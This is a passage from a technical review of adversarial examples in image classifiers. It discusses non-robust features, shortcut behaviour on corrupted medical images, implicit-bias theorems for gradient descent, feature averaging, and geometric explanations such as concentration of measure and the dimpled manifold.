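Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when both methods used a ResNet. Part of this gap comes from the design of the attack. An attack on the full contrastive training loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal representation of the image as far as possible from the original, lowered it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accepted that the separation between methods is not absolute.

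These experiments show that non-robust features are specialised, but not that they stop predicting the label when the images change. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut when it fails in this way.

### Corrupted medical images

A study published in April 2026 comes closer to that definition. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues used five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, and ultrasound and CT scans. For each set they trained three networks:

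1. One had standard training on the original images and could use every feature.
2. One had adversarial training at 4/255, so that it would rely mainly on robust features.
3. One had standard training on adversarial examples labelled with randomly chosen target classes, as in the random-target set, so that it would rely on non-robust features.

They tested all three on ordinary images and on versions with noise, blur, altered contrast, compression and similar damage. Some classes are much more common than others, so they report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

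The third network reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, the tissue slides, where guessing gets 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, chest X-rays with two possible answers, it reached 81.6%. Non-robust features may not account for all of this accuracy, because random targets let some visible features leak into the labels, as Goh showed for CIFAR-10.

The other two networks show what the non-robust features cost and contribute. OctMNIST consists of scans of the retina.

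| Dataset | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On PathMNIST, adversarial training lowered performance by 12.5 points on ordinary images and raised it by 20.9 points on corrupted ones. The networks trained only on non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on the corrupted images in four of the five datasets. Shortcuts behave this way, since they are accurate on familiar data but become nearly useless when the data changes, even if no attacker designed the change.

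PneumoniaMNIST is the exception. There the network with only non-robust features stayed well above chance on corrupted images, and adversarial training did not give the best result. Some non-robust features evidently survive ordinary image corruption, even though a tiny targeted change can reverse them.

The choice of damage also matters, because noise, blur and compression all affect fine detail and so put features that depend on it at a disadvantage. If Benz and colleagues are right about fog and contrast, a test made up only of fog and contrast changes would favour adversarial training much less. Adversarial training may also change more about a network than which features it uses, which further weakens the comparison in the table.

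Mouton and colleagues note that they used artificial corruptions, low-resolution images and a single architecture. They also did not train the standard networks on corrupted images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

Shortcuts usually help on familiar data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, asked whether non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary photographs, without an attack or any change of conditions. They ran a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet:

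| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard network right** | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| **Standard network wrong** | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

They call the 2,140 images in the lower left the jammed set. On their account, non-robust features in these photographs point to the wrong class and overwhelm the visible evidence. In their main comparison of six pairs of networks, the jammed set made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the images.

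To test this, Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail. The standard network, which had got none of the jammed images right before, then got 31.8% of them right. But its accuracy on the images that both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. Fine detail may hurt in some photographs, but it helps in many more, since removing it corrected about 680 jammed images and caused errors on about 4,900 of the others.

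In a grafting experiment, the researchers tested whether the misleading detail works on its own. They combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse content of an image that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail contained a pattern for the wrong class that also worked in other images, the combined image should often get the same wrong label as the jammed one. This happened in 0.17% of cases, barely more than the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. When the researchers split a jammed image and put its own parts back together, the network gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so the splitting itself does not explain the low rate.

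Zhang and colleagues infer that the fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of the image it came from. A simpler possible explanation is that the standard network was nearly undecided between two classes on many of these images, so almost any small change could flip its answer. Its confidence averaged 52% on the jammed set, compared with 66% on the images that it alone got right.

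The effect of cropping 2% of the image edges fits this possibility. In one run, 738 of the 2,140 images left the jammed set and 873 new ones entered it. Zhang and colleagues regard this turnover as evidence that vulnerability moves from image to image instead of disappearing. Near-ties would produce the same turnover, since a small crop resolves some and creates others.

The filtering result also depends partly on how the team chose the images. The standard network had misclassified every jammed image, so any change that altered its answers could raise its accuracy on that set but not lower it.

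Testing whether non-robust features are responsible requires knowing how often two networks disagree when neither has had adversarial training. *Natural Jammers* doesn't measure this, because all 17 of its comparisons between networks pair a standard network with a robust one. Other studies suggest that such disagreement is common. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that an average pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, so exactly one of the two was right on about 15%. The corresponding figure for the two ResNet-50 networks is 14.3%.

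We can use that average to estimate how large the jammed set would be if non-robust features played no special role. The standard ResNet-50 is about 5.7 points more accurate than the robust one. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of images, the less accurate network alone is right on $(15-5.7)/2\approx4.6\%$ of all images. The observed figure is 4.3%.

This estimate is rough because the 66 models include very different designs, and two similar networks should disagree less. But *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement even between separate training runs of the same ResNet on ImageNet, including on images that a network classifies correctly.

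*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other models of similar accuracy. Even two copies that differed only in their random starting parameters disagreed on some images, and the number of these images grew as the training methods became more different. Adversarial training is a different method, so it probably adds some disagreement, but we can't tell how much from the size of the jammed set.

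A fair control would take two standard networks, collect the images that only one of them gets right, and repeat the filtering. If filtering restored the correct answer for far fewer than 31.8% of these images, the case for misleading non-robust features would be much stronger. The experiments so far show that fine detail can lead a network to a wrong answer, but not that this explains why robust networks do better on the images tested.

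### Fragile to attacks, fragile to change

A feature can be non-robust without being a shortcut, and vice versa. Robustness depends on the worst perturbation within a budget, while whether a feature is a shortcut depends on how well it predicts in new conditions. The hospital token is a shortcut, but a person could still see it after a perturbation too faint to notice. In PneumoniaMNIST, non-robust features kept much of their predictive value when the images were noisy or blurred.

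The label "shortcut" fits best for the non-robust features in the other medical datasets, which largely failed under common kinds of image damage. The evidence is weaker for natural photographs, and some of it suggests the label doesn't fit. The retrained networks of Ilyas and colleagues did well on CIFAR-10.1, but the people who collected that set tried to match the original, so the change was mild. A harder test would be to train a network only on non-robust features from one hospital's scans and test it on another's. Mouton and colleagues recommend testing on independently collected data as a next step.

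## Does gradient descent favour non-robust features?

Data can contain non-robust features without forcing a network to use them. Networks with standard training do use them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and three different claims about the reason are easy to confuse:

- Any accurate learner would use these features, because they are among the best predictors available.
- Gradient descent leads to fragile solutions even when a robust solution fits the data equally well.
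- Only certain architectures pick these features up.

Most of the theory since 2022 concerns gradient descent. To test whether gradient descent favours non-robust features, researchers need data for which they can prove that an accurate and robust network exists. Otherwise, a fragile network might be the best that any training method could produce. The theorems therefore use artificial data with a simple structure.

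### Two points on a line

When many solutions fit the training data, a training method tends to reach some of them and not others. This tendency is its implicit bias. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed about the smallest example possible. The training set has two points on a line, −1 with the label −1 and +1 with the label +1. The network has two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

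$$[w_1x+b_1]_+-[w_2x+b_2]_+.$$

The network predicts a point's class from the sign of its output, so it fits both points if the output changes sign anywhere between −1 and +1. A threshold at 0.9 is as accurate as one at 0, but it lets an attacker change the prediction for the point at +1 by moving it 0.1 instead of 1.

In this example, the implicit bias of gradient descent favours robustness. Once gradient descent has classified both points correctly, it moves the threshold towards 0, the most robust position, even though the loss contains no term for robustness. This happens because the threshold lies at $(b_2-b_1)/(w_1-w_2)$, and further training makes the weights grow without limit while the numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting parameters.

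The weights grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, so the threshold's distance from 0 shrinks like $1/\ln t$. In more than a tenth of the simulated runs that fitted both points, the numerator was approaching a value of at least 1. Such a run would need over $10^{40}$ steps to bring the threshold within 0.01 of the best position, which Smorodinsky and colleagues call prohibitively slow. But after 100,000 steps at their step size, a numerator of 1 puts the threshold within roughly 0.1 of the best position, so slow convergence of this kind can't explain why tiny perturbations fool a network. The problem is more serious when gradient descent is converging to a fragile solution.

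### When a large margin makes a network fragile

For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, suppose every training example satisfies $y\,(w\cdot x)\ge1$. The closest example is then at least $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so the solution with the smallest $\|w\|$ gives the largest distance. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards this solution, which is the most robust to ℓ2 attacks on the training set.

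Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved something similar for ReLU networks. They studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network fits the data, its parameters tend towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every } i,$$

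where $N_\theta$ is the network's output. This looks like the linear problem, but $\|\theta\|$ now measures the size of all the parameters together, and small parameters no longer guarantee a large distance between the examples and the boundary.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions. Each input has a single non-zero coordinate, of size $\sqrt d$, and no two inputs share it. Half of the labels are +1 and half are −1. Two networks, each with one neuron per example, give every example an output of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires. With $d=3{,}072$, they compare as follows:

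| | Weights of neuron $j$ | Bias | Squared size of these parameters | ℓ2 robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | $2x_j/d$ | −1 | 1.001 | Withstands any change below 27.7 |
| Fragile network | $x_j/d$ | 0 | 0.0003 | A change of 2.83 turns +1 into −1 |

The bias of −1 keeps each neuron well below its activation threshold for all the other examples. Without the bias, those neurons are exactly at the threshold, so an attacker can activate 1,536 of them at once by adding a small amount of every negative example to a positive one. Each neuron contributes only 0.0013, but together they lower the output by 2. Including the bias makes the parameters larger, so a method's preference for small parameters favours dropping it.

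Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens more generally in two-layer ReLU networks. They assume $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, with a fair share in each class and all nearly at right angles to one another. They also require $m \le (d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. For every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, added to inputs in one class and subtracted from inputs in the other, flips the answer on all the training examples. For the same data, there is also a network that withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$. The result holds for any network width and any starting parameters, provided that training fits the data.

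The proof uses the fact that, at such a solution, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. If a neuron pushes the output towards +1, its weights point towards positive inputs and away from negative ones, and the reverse holds for neurons that push the output towards −1. Subtracting a small multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$ from a positive example lowers the input of every neuron that pushes towards +1 and raises the input of every neuron that pushes towards −1. Some neurons that push towards −1 may start with inputs below zero, where they have no effect, but the first-order conditions limit how far below. A short step brings all of these inputs up to zero, and a second step changes the predicted label.

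The perturbation contains about $1/m$ of each training input. The inputs are nearly perpendicular, so its length is about $\sqrt m\cdot\sqrt d/m=\sqrt{d/m}$. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that hundreds of tiny effects can add up to a large one, but here the effects come from training examples instead of pixels.

In experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, beyond the limit on $m$. One small perturbation still flipped the predictions for all the examples with the smallest margins, which were at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. The labels were random, however, so the perturbation could not contain anything useful for classifying new data. The fragility therefore did not come from features of the data, in the sense used in the 2019 debate.

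### Clusters that belong to two classes

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this limitation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes and has a centre at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. The centres must be nearly at right angles to each other, and $k$ can't be too large relative to $d$. For example, if the centres are placed randomly and the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, $k$ can be about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

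For data drawn from $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network can provably classify almost all new examples correctly and withstand perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$. Gradient flow also finds a network that classifies new examples well, even with far more parameters than training examples, as long as the training data includes every cluster. But a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the trained network's answer on almost every new example. When $k$ is near $\sqrt d$, that perturbation is of order $d^{1/4}$, while the robust network withstands perturbations of order $d^{1/2}$.

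The perturbation points along $u=\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ its label. The sign of $u\cdot x$ matches the label of almost every new example, but a small perturbation can reverse it, so $u\cdot x$ meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The direction depends only on the data distribution, and the same perturbation works on every two-layer network that gradient flow can reach. This is a theoretical example of transfer in which the attack adds real information about the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues inferred from their retraining experiment.

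### Sixteen clusters

A case with sixteen clusters shows where the fragility comes from. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, rescale the data so that each centre has length 1, and take the centres to be exactly perpendicular. Let the first eight clusters be positive and the other eight negative, and ignore the noise. The simplest accurate ReLU network has two neurons:

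$$F(x)=\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{8}\mu_j\cdot x\Big]_+-\Big[\sum_{j=9}^{16}\mu_j\cdot x\Big]_+.$$

One neuron responds to the sum of the positive centres and the other to the sum of the negative ones. At the centre of cluster 1, $\mu_1\cdot x$ is 1 and the other fifteen products are 0, so the output is 1.

An attacker lowers each of the eight positive products by 1/16 and raises each of the eight negative ones by 1/16. This perturbation has length $\sqrt{16}\times\frac1{16}=\frac14$. The positive sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative sum rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output is 0 and any further step in that direction gives the wrong answer.

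The same attack would barely affect a classifier that picks the nearest centre. The product for cluster 1 falls to 15/16, and the highest product for a negative cluster is only 1/16. To fool this classifier, the attacker has to move the input halfway to the centre of a negative cluster, a distance of $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$.

| Number of clusters | Change that fools the two-neuron network | Change that fools the nearest-centre rule |
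|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

With only two clusters, the two-neuron network is as robust as any classifier can be. It becomes fragile as the number of clusters grows, so even in this theory robustness depends as much on the data as on the optimiser.

No training method could make a linear classifier more robust than the two-neuron network. The classifier has to give each of the $K$ centres a score with the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Since the centres are perpendicular, its weight vector must have a length of at least $\sqrt K$, which leaves some centre within $1/\sqrt K$ of the boundary. A wide ReLU network can represent a robust solution, but gradient descent finds a solution that is little more robust than a linear classifier.

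### Feature averaging

Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network is fragile without working out what its neurons compute. Min and Vidal conjectured that the neurons compute the averages in the sixteen-cluster example, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this for a similar setting in *Feature Averaging*. After a finite number of gradient descent steps, the weights of every positive neuron are close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative neurons and centres. Accuracy on new examples is nearly perfect, but it falls to nearly zero under an attack of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

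This happens because of the shape of the ReLU. Early in training, when all the weights are tiny, each example that activates a neuron pulls the neuron's weights towards or away from that example. The ReLU's slope is 1 whenever the neuron is active, however closely the input matches its weights. All the positive clusters that activate a positive neuron therefore pull on its weights equally, and the weights end up pointing towards the average of those clusters.

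The proof's assumptions are strict. The centres are exactly perpendicular, the second layer is fixed, the steps and starting weights are very small, and $d$ must be at least of order $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters means ten billion dimensions, ignoring constants. But the neurons also learned averages in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so the effect probably occurs in far fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

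Li, Pan and colleagues then kept gradient descent but changed the labels. They trained a similar network to predict which of the $k$ clusters an example came from, then combined its predictions into the two original classes. The neurons learned separate centres, and the classifier withstood perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible. Some networks fit all the cluster labels and are still fragile, so the finer labels don't guarantee robustness, but gradient descent found robust networks. Its implicit bias therefore helped robustness with the cluster labels and harmed it with the original class labels, on the same inputs.

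They also tested the idea on photographs. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet-18 to tell the two groups apart and another to recognise all ten classes. When they scored both on the two-group task, the network trained with ten labels was more robust. The same was true for MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits.

Standard networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes are still easy to fool, so ten labels are far from enough to make a network robust. Perhaps each class contains many clusters, such as dogs' faces and dogs seen from the side, and the network averages over them. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that networks similarly combine many local, meaningful features into one fragile feature. Their CIFAR-10 evidence for averaging is narrower than this conjecture, because they retrained only the last two layers of a network that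 already recognised the ten classes.

### Changing the activation function

If averaging happens because a ReLU gives every active example the same pull, a different activation function might prevent it. Min and Vidal raised the ReLU's output to a power $p$ and rescaled it by the size of the neuron's weights:

$$\frac{[w\cdot x]_+^{\,p}}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$, this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger $p$ makes the neuron respond much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. Early in training, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the example and the weights.

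Suppose a neuron's cosines with two positive centres are 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of two to one. With an ordinary ReLU, both centres pull equally, which moves the neuron towards their average. With $p=3$, the pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, or four to one. This is more than the existing ratio of two to one, so the neuron keeps turning towards the first centre until it points almost entirely at it. With $p=2$, the pulls would be two to one and the balance would stay the same.

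In 2024, Min and Vidal proved parts of this account and supported the rest with simulations. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), they proved that, for any $p$ above 2, gradient flow finds a network that withstands perturbations of size close to $\sqrt2/2$, without training on adversarial examples. They also proved that no classifier can do better on these data.

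An experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions illustrated the difference. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all fell far short of the best possible robustness. The network with $p=3$ nearly reached it. For 20 clusters, the averaged solution fails at perturbations of size $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$, and the best classifier fails at 0.71.

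The starting weights matter as well as the activation. They have to be small, because large ones leave adversarial examples in directions where the data hardly vary. The proof also requires each neuron to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others. This is unlikely with random weights in thousands of dimensions, although random starts worked in the experiments.

The evidence from real images is encouraging but limited. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and those with a larger $p$ were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images was also slightly higher than with a ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, as the theory might suggest, so something else may explain the improvement. In another test, larger values of $p$ helped a two-layer classifier that took its inputs from a pretrained ResNet-152.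 That test doesn't show whether the new activation would stop a deep network from learning non-robust features from pixels.

The problem occurs across different architectures. In the 2019 experiments, five convolutional designs learned from the same adversarial examples, and for clustered data, adding layers or switching to tanh did not help. But architecture still matters. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that it could determine which features a network learns, and for clustered data, changing only the activation function can change the outcome.

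### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Li, Pan and colleagues connect feature averaging with simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple rules over complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images, one showing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck. Either image alone was enough to predict the label, but trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the vehicles still predicted the label.

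*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) describes how learning one feature can keep a network from learning others. With the logistic loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the score in favour of the correct label. At the start of training, $m$ is near 0 and the factor is about 0.5. Once one feature has raised $m$ to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The example then contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature, even one that would predict the label equally well.

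This can make a network fragile because an attacker has to change only the feature the network learned first. If the network had used the digit and the vehicle together, the attacker might have had to change both.

But simple features are not necessarily non-robust. A small perturbation need not hide a handwritten digit, for example. Gradient descent can even favour the more robust of two features. Suppose two measurements both predict the label perfectly, one with values of ±1 and the other with values of ±0.1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent gives the first measurement ten times the weight of the second, so it contributes a hundred times as much to the score. An attack of size 0.2 can change the sign of the small measurement but not the large one, so starvation would protect the network from the fragile feature.

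On the clustered data, the averaged solution is simple because it is almost linear, but it is sensitive to changes along every cluster centre at once. The robust solution needs a separate detector for each cluster, one that does not respond to the other clusters. Whether simplicity bias makes a network fragile therefore depends on which accurate rule is simplest for the data.

### Would any accurate learner do the same?

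On clustered data, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Min and Vidal showed that the most accurate classifier possible for their clusters is also very nearly the most robust. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new example the label of the closest training example. Both are accurate when the clusters are tight, but fooling the rule takes a larger perturbation, of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

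With other data, gradient descent is not the cause of the fragility. In the earlier example with two Gaussian clouds, the most accurate classifier is very fragile, and a learner can find it without gradient descent. Any learner that gets close to the best accuracy there has to rely on the fragile direction.

Photographs lie somewhere between these cases. People classify them accurately and barely respond to perturbations that fool a standard network, so a learner can be accurate without relying on non-robust features. But people have seen far more of the world than the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10. A learner with only those images might have to rely much more on non-robust features to be accurate.

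There is some evidence that learners other than ordinary neural networks find non-robust features in the same data. Tsilivis and Kempe found useful, non-robust features in the kernel that describes an extremely wide network. Researchers can compute the solution for such a kernel directly from the training images, without running gradient descent. That rules out explanations that depend on the randomness of small batches or on how a network's internal features change during training. But gradient descent would reach the same solution in a network of that width, so the kernel solution may share its implicit bias.

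Decision trees are a more independent test, since the usual methods for building them don't use gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reported in 2016 that adversarial examples for neural networks also fooled decision trees trained on MNIST. This shows that models can be vulnerable without gradient descent, although not necessarily for the same reason as neural networks. A tree often classifies an image by checking whether individual pixels are above some value, so changing a few of those pixels might fool it.

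### From clusters to photographs

Adversarial training also uses gradient descent and makes networks much more robust, so gradient descent can find robust solutions when the loss rewards them. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses gradient descent for linear classifiers on a logistic loss that uses the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of each example. It shows that the weights tend towards the direction with the largest margin under attack. An earlier proof had required step sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt d$.

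Changing the data can also improve robustness. Standard training on the robust set, with the usual optimiser and architecture, gave networks some robustness to small perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found that the set still contained non-robust features, so the networks' failure against larger perturbations doesn't show that the optimiser caused it.

The theorems are consistent with this evidence because they apply to particular combinations of data, labels, architecture and loss. Gradient descent finds a fragile network when a ReLU network is trained to separate two classes that each contain many nearly perpendicular clusters. It finds a robust one when there are only two clusters, when each cluster has its own label, or when the activation function gives more weight to close matches.

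The claim about gradient descent is therefore the best supported of the three, but only in this conditional form. Researchers have proved it for two-layer networks on artificial data. For photographs it remains a plausible hypothesis, because nobody has yet found a network that is both as accurate as the best standard networks and robust to perturbations of the usual size. Without such a network, researchers can't tell how often gradient descent reaches a non-robust solution when a robust one would fit equally well, and how often the architecture and training images allow no such robust solution.

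## Could the geometry of a network's representations be the cause?

The theorems about gradient descent concern which of several accurate solutions a network learns. Other researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in geometry. Early ideas, such as boundary tilting and the linear explanation, concerned the space of possible images, while more recent work looks at how a network arranges features inside its layers.

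### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But an attack confined to the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

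They proved that the errors on such a sphere can't be far away. If any model at all misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is $2.33/22.4\approx0.10$. To double the distance, the model would have to cut its error rate to about two in a million.

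The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point we choose as the pole, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. The errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so most points are still close to an error. On the spheres, ordinary test error is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples, even without faint patterns in the data.

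Photographs and handwritten digits are not spread out so evenly. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. A real convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network to be much more robust than this one without being more accurate.

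### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result that applies even to a classifier with no test errors. Their images fill a cube in which each of the $n$ pixel values runs from 0 to 1. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let $U$ be the highest probability density of that class's images. $U$ is 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube, and it grows as they bunch together. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result for ℓ2 attacks. With a probability of at least

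$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a distance of $\varepsilon$.

If $U=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the probability is at least 99.3%. An attacker who spreads a change of size 1 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by less than 5 levels. But the bound depends heavily on $U$. Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over the region where each pixel value stays within one half of its range. Then $U=2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images.

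The images in a real class are far more bunched together than that, because neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Shafahi and colleagues showed that this bunching matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier. The larger digits are therefore no easier to attack relative to their size, much as Tanay and Griffin had found with linear classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values each, to CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training.

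Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption directly by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of smaller sizes. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the possible images, which is the opposite of what the theorems require. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolutions for all kinds of networks. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the images or from the design of the networks.

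*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random parameters have adversarial examples. These networks have learned nothing from data, so features of the data can't be the reason. But their answers are also meaningless, so a small change that flips one would not help another network to recognise cats.

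Concentration of measure competes with non-robust features as an explanation because it would make adversarial examples unavoidable whatever a network had learned. The argument holds for spheres and evenly filled cubes, but its main assumption fails for photographs, and it does not explain the retraining result.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from a picture like Tanay and Griffin's sheet of paper, in which photographs lie close to a low-dimensional surface (a manifold). In their account, training first moves the boundary between two classes very close to the whole surface. It then bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. As a result, every photograph is a short distance from the boundary,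 in a direction that leads off the surface, where there are no training images.

The model also gives a geometric account of the retraining experiment. Take two classes, cats and guacamole, and put all the original photographs at height 0. Anything above the boundary counts as a cat, and the boundary of the first network is a distance $h$ from each photograph. The attack moves each photograph through the boundary and equally far beyond it:

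| Photograph | First network's boundary | Altered photograph | New label | Second network's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | $-h$ | $-2h$ | Guacamole | $-h$ |
| Guacamole | $+h$ | $+2h$ | Cat | $+h$ |

According to Shamir and colleagues, the second network's boundary first moves close to the shifted surface and then bends back by $h$ to put each image on the side that matches its new label. The resulting boundary is nearly the same as the first network's, so the second network labels ordinary cats correctly.

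The argument depends on the boundary following the shifted surface. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the altered images, and by a wider margin, but all the original photographs would then lie exactly on it. The model also doesn't explain how either network puts dimples in the right places for photographs outside its training set, which requires having learned something that distinguishes cats from guacamole.

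The evidence for the geometry itself is better. Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, and split PGD perturbations into a part along the surface and a part leading off it. The part off the surface looked like noise and was almost enough by itself to change the label. The part along the surface was small and barely affected the network, but it made visual sense. In one attack that changed the label from airplane to ship, it coloured the grass blue like the sea. However, attacks on the two-sphere data caused errors without leaving the surface, so not every adversarial example depends on moving off it.

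Shamir and colleagues describe their model as complementary to the account of non-robust features, and associate those features with directions off the surface. This association requires photographs to vary at least slightly in those directions, because a useful feature must correlate with the label, and a measurement that is the same for every photograph can't. Photographs may well vary in those directions, since the autoencoder compresses images heavily and may discard fine detail that differs between classes. If so, the dimpled manifold model describes where the boundary runs when a network uses such detail. Shared non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, which Shamir and colleagues leave open.

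### How small interferences add up

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and researchers who study how networks work internally often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that store more features than a layer has numbers by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs, so few of them clash at the same time.

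The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length 1, the layer's output is $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the next layer reads for feature $j$ as

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference from all the other features.

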